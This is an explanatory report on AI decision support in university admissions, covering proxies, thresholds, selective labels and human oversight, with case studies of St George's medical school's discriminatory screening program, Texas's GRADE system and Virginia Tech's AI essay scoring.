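# AI in university administration: who decides, how errors are found, and what human oversight achieves

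## What AI decision support in a university is, and where it can go wrong

AI decision support is software that scores, ranks, flags, summarises or recommends, while people formally make the decision. In a university, an admissions officer might use it to choose among applicants, an adviser to decide which students to call, a committee to award grants or an administrator to check a syllabus. *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), a conference session from EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education, covers uses throughout enrolment: finding and writing to prospective students, reviewing their applications, estimating who will accept an offer and putting together financial aid.

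In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Academic Operations*, a survey report for AACRAO, the American association of registrars and admissions officers, Kilgore (2026) sorts AI tools into four kinds. Conversational tools are chatbots that answer routine questions. Generative tools draft text. Predictive tools use past records to forecast, for example, which students will need academic support. Prescriptive tools also recommend an action, such as a timetable or an intervention. Predictive and prescriptive tools clearly support decisions. A generative tool does too when an officer relies on its summary of a file instead of reading the file.

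In an automated decision, by contrast, a rule determines the outcome without a person deciding the case (legal definitions differ). Such a decision need not involve AI. For *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed admissions leaders at four-year colleges on behalf of the College Board, which runs the SAT. They found that 35% of the colleges admit at least some applicants automatically on criteria set by a state or university system, and 38% apply their own formula to at least some. Holistic review, an overall human judgement of grades, essays, context and institutional goals without a fixed formula, is used by 88%. An applicant can use a transcript to check a guaranteed-admission rule, but nobody can check a holistic judgement that way, so it is hard to tell what a tool contributed to one.

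Decision authority is the power to settle an outcome in practice, and the person who signs the decision may not hold it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to software that suggested the best employment program for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the software had almost no decision authority. By contrast, an officer who confirms every score without opening the file leaves the decision to the software and has little more than formal power. Human oversight is the work of people who monitor a system's output and can correct, override or stop it, so a signature alone is not enough. An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's score or recommendation.

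*The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports a February 2025 survey in which a self-selected group of graduate admissions staff rated uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Of the possible uses by graduate programs, they gave the lowest rating, 1.54, to judging an applicant's overall quality with no further human evaluation. About a fifth were unsure about using AI to pick out student characteristics from application materials or to understand an application's context. These uses matter most for decision support, because a tool can influence how an application is judged even when a person makes the decision.

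### One application and the points where authority can move

Before any applicant's file arrives, the designers of admissions software must choose what it will predict. University records don't measure promise directly, so designers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. One candidate is the risk of not completing a degree, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* lists among the factors in college admissions. Others are first-year grades and the scores given by past readers, and each proxy would favour somewhat different applicants. An admissions officer who overrides individual scores does not change which proxy the software uses. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where widely used tools for selecting patients for extra care predicted future costs instead of illness because billing records were available.

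For students already enrolled, an institution must also choose whether to rank them by need or by benefit. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, X is what the institution has on record about a person, Y is the outcome that followed, Y(0) is the outcome if the institution does nothing, and Y(1) is the outcome if it steps in. Most tools predict E[Y | X], the expected outcome based on past records, and those records may mix students who got help with students who did not. A ranking by need would use E[Y(0) | X], how people would probably fare without help. A ranking by benefit would use E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference that help would probably make. These rankings can differ a lot. For example, a student who is leaving because the family is moving away is at very high risk but will gain nothing from tutoring. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the neediest first,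 but they want institutions to make that goal explicit and debate it.

Universities also use AI to interpret transcripts. Syracuse University has AI put grades on a uniform scale, and the University of Pennsylvania, according to Higher Ed Dive, uses AI to keep the interpretation of transcripts and grading scales consistent. Penn calls its uses "administrative rather than evaluative", and its staff check the results before they affect a file. That description fits a task like spotting a missing page, but it fits grade conversion less well, because deciding what 14 out of 20 at a French lycée is worth on an American four-point scale is already a judgement about the applicant. The converted grade can also affect how the file is read. Among colleges that review some or most of their applicants holistically, but not all, 82% told Bloem and colleagues that grade average or class rank influences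 who gets that review.

Some tools shape the evidence that reviewers see. Caltech had early applicants with research projects answer questions from an AI-powered voice on video, and faculty and admissions officers then reviewed the recordings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews*. The reviewers could judge only the answers to questions the software had asked. Summaries can also limit what reviewers see. Stony Brook University is testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that highlight what an officer should consider, Fortune (2025) reported. Officers see what a summary omits only if they open the original, and summaries save time largely because officers don't open it.

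The file then joins a queue. If an office reads files in order of predicted score, it reads the highest-scoring ones while staff are fresh and places are still open. Low-scoring applicants aren't rejected outright, but few places remain when staff reach their files.

A score in an applicant's file gives the application reader a starting point. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill states on its website that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, while trained people evaluate every application. Even if both statements are true, it is unclear how far readers' evaluations depart from the scores they see.

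Scores affect decisions mostly through thresholds. Liu and colleagues write the common rule as π(X) = 1 if R(X) > t, and 0 otherwise, where R(X) is the predicted risk for a person with record X, t is the threshold, and π(X) is whether the action is taken. The value of t may come from the budget, or from a view about which kind of mistake is worse. Either way, it is a policy, though it may look like a software setting. When there are two scores, an office can also set a discrepancy threshold, the gap above which another reader steps in. At Virginia Tech, where AI supplies one of two essay scores, the gap must exceed two points on a 12-point scale.

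The effect of an AI flag also depends on the default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. Golden West College in California uses AI to flag applications that are probably fake, which fraudsters file to collect student aid. A college could freeze each flagged application until someone clears it, or let it go forward until someone stops it. Even with identical software, the flag determines the outcome of every case staff never reach under the first policy and none of them under the second.

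### Errors that show and errors that do not

A false positive is a case that a tool wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it should have flagged but did not. Who an error harms depends on what the flag means. A false positive in fraud detection blocks an honest student, while a false positive in a search for promising applicants helps a weak applicant.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and exactly 100 of the applicants would do well if admitted. The office admits the 100 people a tool flags as promising.

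| | Would do well | Would not do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Rejected | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The 30 weak students who got in are false positives, and the 30 capable people among the rejected are false negatives. The tool classified 940 of 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy was 94%, but a tool that rejected everybody would reach 90%. Real tools can make many errors of both kinds. Liu and colleagues cite a widely deployed hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, that missed 67% of the patients who had it while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

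Charles Murphy, who runs admission at Rice University, raised a related doubt about software that detects AI-written essays, asking whether being right 90% of the time is good enough. If 100 of 1,000 applicants submitted machine-written essays and the detector misjudged 10% of each group, it would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 honest writers. Half of the applicants it flagged would be falsely accused.

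Errors also differ in whether they are random or systematic. A tired reader who marks one essay too low and the next too high is making random errors, which a second reading often exposes. A systematic error goes the same way every time, such as marking down essays written in a plain style. Juan Espinoza, Virginia Tech's vice provost for enrolment management, told the Los Angeles Times that "The AI is consistent", unlike people, who get tired. Consistency helps against random error but not against systematic error, which consistent software will apply to every essay in the pool.

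Two tools with the same 94% accuracy can give the same applicant different scores, which is called predictive multiplicity. Each tool could find 70 of the 100 capable applicants, but not the same 70. When the tools disagree about an applicant, the university's choice of product may determine the outcome.

A real admissions office sees only the top row of the table. It learns that 70 of the 100 students it admitted did well, but not how the 900 it rejected would have done. The top row would be the same whether the pool held 70 capable applicants, all admitted using the tool's ranking, or 400, of whom 330 were rejected. Even a perfect ranking would have led the office to reject 300 of those 400, because it had only 100 places. The office also couldn't tell whether the capable applicants it rejected were a random mix or all came from one kind of school.

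Outcomes are visible only for the people who were selected, so the data cannot show which rejections were wrong. This is called the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the data contain everything the past decision-makers knew. Part of the difficulty is that these corrections require what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of either decision. If admissions officers always rejected applicants from certain schools, there are no records from which to estimate how those applicants would have done.

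The problem gets worse when the officers knew things the data don't record, such as the impression an applicant made in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers for this situation, and only for certain measures of error. It reaches exact answers by assuming overlap and assuming that the recorded data account for who was selected. The same gap affects tests of a new tool, because the evaluation data come from the decision system one wants to improve, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

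*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that past decisions also change the outcomes a model learns from, although many methods treat the two as independent. If advisers tutor a student because of a high risk score, the student may pass, and the record will then show the pass but not the earlier risk.

### How errors come to light

To find errors, universities most often mention review before the decision. An officer compares the output with the file and can catch a misread grade or a summary that leaves out a prize. This works only if the officer has the original, some time and the power to override the output. Review is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can hardly detect a consistent bias, such as taking half a point off for a plain style, because the deduction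 looks reasonable in any single essay.

An auditor can find patterns across many decisions that no single file reveals, by comparing scores between groups or having people reread a sample of files without seeing the tool's score. Audits can establish less about rejected applicants, because the university only sees how admitted students perform, a problem known as selective labels. An office could learn more by admitting a few applicants from below the threshold and following their progress, though this would use scarce places. Audits usually come too late to help the people whose files are sampled.

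People who appeal a decision may know something the office doesn't, for example that their grade was 17 and not 11. But they can contest only what they know about. At Chapel Hill, the student newspaper reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and style of applicants' essays, and the university updated its admissions website after the report drew criticism. Even where the use of AI is public, an applicant who is rejected without reasons has little basis for an appeal.

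Few universities seem to have ways to find problems once an AI tool is in use. For the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*, Flaherty and Custer (2026) asked American technology chiefs what their institutions do about student safety and AI. While 47% said their institutions assess tools for potential harm before students get access, 21% said they review tool safety regularly and 17% said they have a mechanism for reporting concerns. The question was about safety in general, so these figures are at best a rough guide to practice in admissions or advising.

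### Who answers for the outcome

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and that someone can demand its correction. AACRAO (2026) turns this into questions for registrars to settle before they deploy a tool: who checks the output before it enters the files, who answers for mistakes, how a student gets an error corrected, and how much it would cost to undo one.

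When a university buys its software, the knowledge needed to explain a score and the power to change it tend to be split among several parties. The vendor knows how the model works, but its customer is the university, not the applicant. The vendor's accuracy figures may also be of little use because, as Liu and colleagues point out, developers usually build and test such models on a different population from the one a buyer will apply them to. The office that chose the product, and perhaps the threshold, may be unable to explain a particular score. The officer who signs the decision can explain why they signed it, but may not be able to explain the score either. An applicant who asks why their score was low may therefore find no one who can both explain it and change it.

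Responsibility is often unclear inside the university too. Kilgore found that the provost has primary responsibility for adopting AI in academic operations, such as scheduling and curriculum management, at 36% of institutions, and the head of IT at 29%; 11% of respondents did not know who did. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 19% of technology chiefs reported no formal process for governing AI, and another 24% described fragmented approaches without a formal structure. Staff sometimes do not know that an AI tool is in use. One respondent in EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* said that AI comes embedded in the school's software packages, "so you don't really know when you are being prompted".

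### How common the tools are

The best figures on admissions come from Bloem and colleagues, who contacted about 2,800 institutions in July 2025 and received 345 responses. In the 2024–25 admissions cycle, 33% of respondents used AI chatbots, 18% used AI for recruitment and 13% used it for statistical analysis of enrolment. Few used AI on the applications themselves: 5% used it to sort and process files, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them. A further 19% were considering using AI to analyse written materials and 16% were considering automated scoring, so the current figures are probably higher.

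Flaherty and Custer's figure looks much larger, with 28% of the technology chiefs they surveyed in March and April 2026 reporting AI in "admissions processes". Forty percent reported it in administrative processes such as scheduling, up from 21% a year before. But only 130 of 2,379 people answered, and "admissions processes" could mean chatbots as well as essay scoring. Outside admissions, Kilgore found in September 2025 that 11% of 167 American institutions used AI in academic operations and 11% were introducing it. Only four of them used machine learning to predict student success. Kilgore calls these data exploratory, and Coursedog, which sells software for such operations, sponsored the report.

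Counting official tools may miss much of the AI use in a university. It would not include, for example, an admissions officer who pastes an essay into a private chatbot account. In autumn 2025, 1,960 higher education employees responded to an EDUCAUSE survey sponsored by Zoom. Only 6% had used AI for "application screening" in the previous six months, an item that may include job applications. But 61% had used it to summarise long documents or meetings, and 56% had used tools that their institution does not provide.

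Some surveys report higher figures, but they deserve little weight. *Less Than 10% of Higher Education Has No Intention of Adopting AI* (Sutherland, 2026) reports a poll by Ellucian, which sells administrative software to universities, in which 66% of institutions used AI, up from 49% a year earlier. The poll counted any use of AI. Shimabukuro (2026) still repeats a 2023 survey by the website Intelligent.com, in which half of admissions offices already used AI and eight in ten would do so by 2024. In the College Board's survey, no single use had spread beyond a third of colleges by the 2024–25 cycle, and hardly any college used AI to evaluate applicants, so the Intelligent.com survey does not show how colleges choose their students.

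In Inside Higher Ed's 2026 surveys, 32% of college presidents said their institution uses AI for planning and decision-making, compared with about 12% of technology chiefs. Differences between the samples may partly explain the gap. Presidents may also be counting uses that their technology offices do not know about.

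## Two early screening programs: St George's Hospital Medical School and the University of Texas at Austin

Universities used software to screen applicants long before anyone surveyed the practice. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. From 2013 to 2019, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to sort applications to its doctoral program. Both systems were meant to save staff time by reproducing decisions that staff already made.

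### How St George's automated its selectors

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's, was one of the assessors who read application forms. In the 1970s he began writing a program to do this work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He studied how he and his colleagues screened candidates and wrote rules to mimic them. He hoped to save time. He also hoped to make selection fairer, because the assessors were inconsistent and a program would treat every form the same way.

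At the first screening, St George's rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone. It made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed.

Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a "90-95% correlation" with the selection panel's, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). That year the computer and the human assessors graded the same applicants. IEEE Spectrum describes the result as agreement 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different measure, since two sets of scores can correlate closely even if one is always lower. The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 the program made all the initial selection decisions instead of supporting human ones, and people decided only about the applicants it let through.

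The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race, equivalent to about one in eight of the school's roughly 500 interview places.

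### How the discrimination came to light

Some staff knew about the problem years before the school acted. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep this confidential. According to an internal memo quoted in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), silence was important "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had worked on discrimination for years. Other staff, worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, reviewed the program and noticed that it gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

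Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, worked outside the admissions office. In 1986 they published a paper with evidence of racial and sexual discrimination in student selection across London's medical schools. Collier also wrote several letters to the dean asking how St George's chose its students. In December 1986 the two lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act.

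Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that the school said it had no idea the program took account of race, and that nobody had raised this when staff reviewed it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the memo about Evans. The Commission's criticism was that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias.

The school's student body also made discrimination look unlikely. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge attributes this to the many minority students who got in through clearing, in which universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37% came through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants. These figures suggest that the normal selection process had passed over minority applicants who went on to get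 the grades, which is something selective labels usually hide. They do not show how many of these students the program itself had rejected.

### Why the Commission could prove it

The Commission for Racial Equality found in its report *Medical school admissions* (1988) that St George's had discriminated by race and sex.

Discrimination by a human panel is hard to prove. An assessor can always blame a rejection on a weak reference or a dull personal statement, and a single case rarely disproves that explanation. Statistics might reveal a pattern, but British universities did not then record applicants' ethnicity. Discrimination by a program is easier to prove because an investigator can read the deduction in the code, or change only the surname on a form and run the program again. Rescoring a whole year's applicants without the deduction would show who lost an interview because of it. According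 to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught only because its bias was in a program.

Later evidence supports the view that selectors elsewhere behaved in much the same way. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* covered 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other factors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. Anyone with access to the St George's program could have found this kind of bias by reading its rules, but finding it in human decisions took a national study.

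The consequences for the school were mild. The Commission could have served a formal notice against it but chose not to. St George's scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. An education minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School*. Three places is very few if up to 60 people a year had lost interviews, although not all of them would have received an offer.

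The Commission also recommended that all staff who use such a program find out what it contains, that no one person be solely responsible for any stage of selection, and that application forms ask about ethnic origin. National monitoring of applicants by race began in 1990. According to the Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, speaking out damaged Burke's career; the school reduced his role and he never became a professor.

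### How GRADE worked

The Texas department had a workload problem much like Franglen's. In the early 1990s it received about 200 doctoral applications a year, and at least two faculty members read each one. By 2012 the number had almost tripled. Austin Waters, a graduate student, built GRADE with Risto Miikkulainen, a professor in the department. As Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, explain, the system estimated the probability that the admissions committee would admit each applicant:

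p(admit | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

Here x is a list of 427 numbers that describes the application, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. The developers fitted the weights to 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 by minimising

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is +1 if the committee admitted applicant i and −1 if it rejected them. The first sum is large when the model's predictions differ from the committee's decisions. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, with λ setting its strength, and it pushes the weights of less useful inputs to exactly zero. Only 58 weights were left, few enough for a person to read through.

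GRADE's inputs included grades, scores on the GRE (a standard test for graduate admission), research area, preferred adviser and previous universities, which faculty members had sorted into "elite", "good" and "other". GRADE also used the rate at which the department had admitted applicants from each university. If a university had sent few applicants or none, GRADE used an estimate closer to the admission rate for other universities with few past applicants.

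The system reduced recommendation letters to patterns of word use. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. The developers left out the applicant's personal statement because it did not improve the predictions. They also had no reliable way to extract publications, awards or the letter writers' identities, so they told reviewers to look for these themselves.

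In 2013 GRADE gave each of 588 applicants a score from 0 to 5, along with a note of the strongest and weakest points in the file. The scores determined how much attention each file had to receive:

| GRADE score | Applications | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

Reviewers then looked again at 103 applications close to the line between admission and rejection, or somewhat further from it if a reviewer had clearly disagreed with GRADE. The whole committee met to make the final decisions.

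The developers estimated that the process took 145 hours of faculty time, compared with about 549 hours under the old system, a saving of 74%. The real saving was probably smaller, because some committee members ignored their instructions and wrote another 150 full reviews, which the developers left out of their estimate as unnecessary. At the average of 20 minutes each, those reviews add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

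### What agreement with past decisions measures

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly in 2013. The committee admitted only 92 of the 588 applicants, so a model that rejected everybody would have been right 84.4% of the time, or for about 16 fewer applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen call the accuracy figure "not very meaningful" on its own. They point to a more useful result, which is that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants while rejecting almost nobody the committee admitted. That suits a tool meant to shorten the review of weak applications, but it only shows that GRADE agreed with the committee.

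GRADE estimated the probability that the committee would admit an applicant, given the application file. A department that wants successful students needs the probability that the applicant would do well in the program, and agreement with the committee's decisions does not show how close the two probabilities are. Suppose a committee always rejected capable applicants from little-known colleges. A model that copied the committee perfectly would score 100% for agreement, while a better model that recommended those applicants would score lower. The same limit applies to current admissions models trained on past decisions.

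The 1979 test at St George's had this flaw. If the panel was marking down non-European names, removing that deduction from Franglen's program would have made it match the panel less closely, so the program would have done better on the test by copying the prejudice.

Lowry and Macpherson argue that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The program's match with the panel is too rough to establish this. If the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10% of the 2,000 applicants, as IEEE Spectrum's version implies, they disagreed on 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 who may have lost interviews. The program could therefore have been somewhat more or less biased than the panel and still have matched its decisions this closely. It also applied the same deduction to every form, whereas some human assessors may have been less prejudiced than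 others.

GRADE's published accuracy figure has a further weakness because it comes from the 2013 season, when the committee could see GRADE's scores. Reviewers in a 2012 trial had worked without seeing them. When a reviewer agreed with GRADE during a quick check, the developers counted the reviewer's score as identical to GRADE's. Even so, reviewers' scores were within 0.2 points of GRADE's on only 40% of files, compared with 50.3% for pairs of human reviewers. The developers expected GRADE to improve as they added each year's decisions to its training data, but the people making those decisions would already have seen its scores.

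The developers defend GRADE as a tool built to reproduce the committee's judgement, not to improve on it. If a department is satisfied with its past decisions and only wants to decide faster, agreement with those decisions is a reasonable test. The developers also tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin to the inputs, and the model gave all three zero weight. In The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), Miikkulainen said that, as far as they could measure, the process "did not add biases".

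The zero weights are evidence against a large separate deduction of the kind St George's used, but they don't rule out bias through other inputs. If a committee undervalued women's colleges or historically Black universities, as critics suggested, the model could reproduce that through its school ratings without a separate weight on gender or race. The penalty on weights also removes effects that are real but too small to improve the predictions much, which is a particular problem for groups with few applicants in the data.

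### Whether a quick check was a safeguard

The university stressed that GRADE never admitted or rejected anyone, because at least one faculty member evaluated applicants at each stage. This differed from St George's, where the computer did the first screening alone. But for most files the faculty member did only a brief check, which took roughly four minutes, about a fifth as long as a full review. Disagreeing with GRADE took much more work than agreeing, because a reviewer who disagreed had to do a full review, while one who agreed did not have to enter a score.

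Of the 440 files assigned to a quick check, 362 received no further review. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that a reviewer who hears that the algorithm recommended rejection will "inevitably" see the file differently. Some evidence suggests that reviewers did think for themselves. The largest disagreements were over applicants who got very low scores from GRADE but middling ones from reviewers, perhaps because the reviewers could see publications that were not available to GRADE. Many of these applicants were still rejected.

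The 150 extra reviews come closest to testing whether quick checks missed good applicants, and the developers say these reviews did not affect the outcome. But an audit would need blind reviews, and GRADE's scores were visible in the review system.

### Why Texas dropped GRADE

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but did not announce this until December. On November 30, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the system on Twitter. The next day, while Waters and Miikkulainen were presenting GRADE to Maryland's physics department, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it was aware that such systems could encode bias. The university later gave a different reason, saying that changes in the data and software had made GRADE too hard to maintain. Both reasons may have contributed. The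 public criticism can explain the timing of the announcement but not the decision, which the department had made months earlier.

Manish Raghavan, who was researching algorithmic bias at Cornell University, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between demographic groups. The department was well placed to do so because it had the applications, a model with only 58 active weights and, as the developers' own experiment shows, data on gender and ethnicity. Applicants were much less able to find a problem. The university declined to tell The Register whether it had explicitly informed them that an algorithm screened their applications.

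## AI readers in admissions offices: Virginia Tech, Syracuse and Edith Cowan

GRADE reduced recommendation letters to patterns of word use and ignored the applicant's personal statement. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can process a whole essay or transcript and return a score, a summary or a recommendation. Virginia Tech uses one to score application essays. Syracuse University uses AI to prepare files for its admissions staff, and Edith Cowan University in Australia uses it to recommend outcomes. Virginia Tech and Syracuse say people make every admission decision, while Edith Cowan hopes to let its system make some offers on its own.

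### How Virginia Tech scores essays

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short answers of up to 120 words each instead of the usual long personal essay. In *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, a Forbes interview from August 2025, Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, said that grades, course difficulty and choice of major carry the most weight, and that the essays provide "an additional lens" for certain majors. An essay score therefore has limited influence on the decision, and probably matters most for borderline applicants to those majors.

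Until 2025, two trained people at Virginia Tech scored each answer from 1 to 12, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and a language model score each answer, and the university says a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university also says that the model only confirms the human reader's score. It has not said in its announcements whether the model's score also counts towards the final essay score, or whether readers can see it before they give their own.

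### Where the 8,000 hours come from

From the previous year's applications, Espinoza estimated that the tool saves at least 8,000 hours, according to Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. The university had 57,622 first-year applicants for autumn 2025, and a human reader spends about two minutes on an answer:

57,622 applicants × 4 answers = 230,488 answers

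230,488 answers × 2 minutes ≈ 7,700 hours

One human reading of every answer takes about 7,700 hours, so the time saved is that of the second human reading. In the Forbes interview, Espinoza spoke of nearly 500,000 essays and close to 16,000 hours. Two readings of 230,488 answers make about 461,000 readings, so Espinoza probably counted each answer twice.

The estimate leaves out the extra readings that the new threshold causes. Suppose the person's score and the model's score each differ from a fair score by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the two scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points and would exceed two points for roughly 16% of answers. That would require about 36,000 extra readings, or 1,200 hours, and reduce the net saving to about 6,500 hours. Under the old rule, the same errors would have sent only about 0.5% of answers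 to a third reader. If the standard deviation of each error were 1.5 points, about 35% of answers would need another reader and the net saving would fall to about 5,500 hours.

Much of the time saved belonged to volunteers, the 200 to 300 faculty and staff members whom Virginia Tech recruited and trained each year as second readers. The admissions office did not pay for this work directly, so its own gain is mainly speed. Virginia Tech (2025) planned to announce early decisions for that year's applicants in late February and regular decisions in mid-March, and it hoped the new system would bring decisions forward to late January. But it also moved its early application deadline from November 15 to November 1, so about half of the expected one-month gain for early applicants could come from the earlier deadline rather than the AI.

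### Which errors the two-point rule catches

A discrepancy threshold works by comparing two scores, so it can only reveal errors that make them differ. Let q be the score an answer deserves, b an error that the reader and the model share, and e₁ and e₂ their separate errors. The scores and the gap between them are:

Human score = q + b + e₁

Model score = q + b + e₂

Gap = e₁ − e₂

The shared error b cancels out. However large it is, it does not affect whether another person reads the answer.

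A model that learns from readers' scores can easily learn their errors too. Espinoza said that Virginia Tech's researchers trained the AI on the last few admission cycles to identify "key patterns in the answers". If readers in those years marked down answers written in a plain style, the model could learn to do the same, much as the St George's program reproduced its selectors' treatment of foreign names. The hypothetical cases below all concern an answer that deserves an 8.

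| Case | Human score | Model score | Gap | Second person reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tired reader scores too low | 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Reader and model both mark down plain style | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Reader marks down plain style, model does so slightly | 5 | 7 | 2 | No |
| Reader is fair, model marks down plain style | 8 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

The new system handles a tired reader better than the old one did. Under the old system, scores of 4 and 8 from two people would not have triggered a third reading, because they did not differ by more than four points.

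Where the model has learned a bias, however, the biased reader's score stands under the rule, while a colleague is asked to review the fair reader's score. The third row in the table may be the most realistic. If three in ten past readers took three points off for plain style and the others took off nothing, a model trained on all their scores would learn to deduct about one point on average. Its scores would be fairer than those of the harshest readers, but too close to theirs to trigger a review.

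Two readers could also share a prejudice under the old system, but with 200 or more readers, an applicant had some chance of getting two with different habits, and had several such chances across four answers. The model's scoring tendencies are the same for every answer in the pool.

### What is known about the model's accuracy

Virginia Tech's *Updates to 2025-26 undergraduate admissions process* names Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university who studies AI in the workplace, as leader of the research team. The university says the team trained the model, tested it for accuracy and fairness, and validated it, but gives no figures. Neither validation data nor results from the first admission cycle appear to be public.

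Espinoza told Forbes that, after three years of work, the researchers could show that their system was as effective as a real person. This may mean that the model agrees with a human reader about as often as two human readers agree with each other. If so, the researchers used the same kind of test that the St George's program passed in 1979. A model that had copied its readers' prejudices could also pass such a test.

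Hickman also worked on *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, a paper in Science Advances. According to Times Higher Education's *Using AI in admissions ‘more equitable and transparent’*, that research involved nearly 310,000 students who applied to American institutions in 2008 and 2009. The work gave Hickman relevant experience, but it does not validate the Virginia Tech tool, which scores different questions on a different scale. Those applicants also had no chatbots to help them write.

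The only figure from the first cycle is the time saved so far, which Espinoza put at about 8,000 hours in Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*, a Bulgarian version of Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). He had given the same figure in December 2025, based on the previous year's applications, so it may be an estimate rather than a measurement.

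Virginia Tech could learn a lot from records it presumably already has, such as how many answers went to a second person and how often that person agreed with the model's score. To find errors that the model and readers share, it would need independent readers to rescore a random sample of answers on which the model and the first reader agreed. Rescoring 2,300 answers, or about 1% of the total, would take 77 hours at two minutes each.

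### Why Chapel Hill stopped scoring essays

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had used automated essay scores for years before Virginia Tech did. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) traced the practice to 2019. The software, Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade, rated writing quality from one to four. The university trained it on scores from its strongest evaluators, which should have kept out some of the errors of weaker ones. Application readers could override the score. The university budgeted up to $53,000 for the service in the 2024–25 cycle.

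Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said she did not think a decision would ever depend on the essay score alone. According to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025), internal presentations from January 2023 showed that the office needed to change many provisional decisions to meet its targets, for example by moving 700 North Carolina residents out of the admitted group and 175 international applicants into it. Staff were told to pay attention to automated essay scores, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when they reversed decisions. An applicant close to the line could therefore have lost a place partly because of the essay score.

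Some students had found out about the scores before the newspaper did, because American privacy law gives students the right to see their admissions files. Two students who had been admitted learned of their scores this way, one in 2020 and the other in 2024. The law did not give the same right to rejected applicants, who had the most reason to question a score.

Chapel Hill has since dropped the scores. A university spokesperson said applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). Chatbots are good at what the software measured, such as grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure. If most essays score a 3 or a 4, the score no longer separates applicants, and those with low scores may mainly be people who wrote without help.

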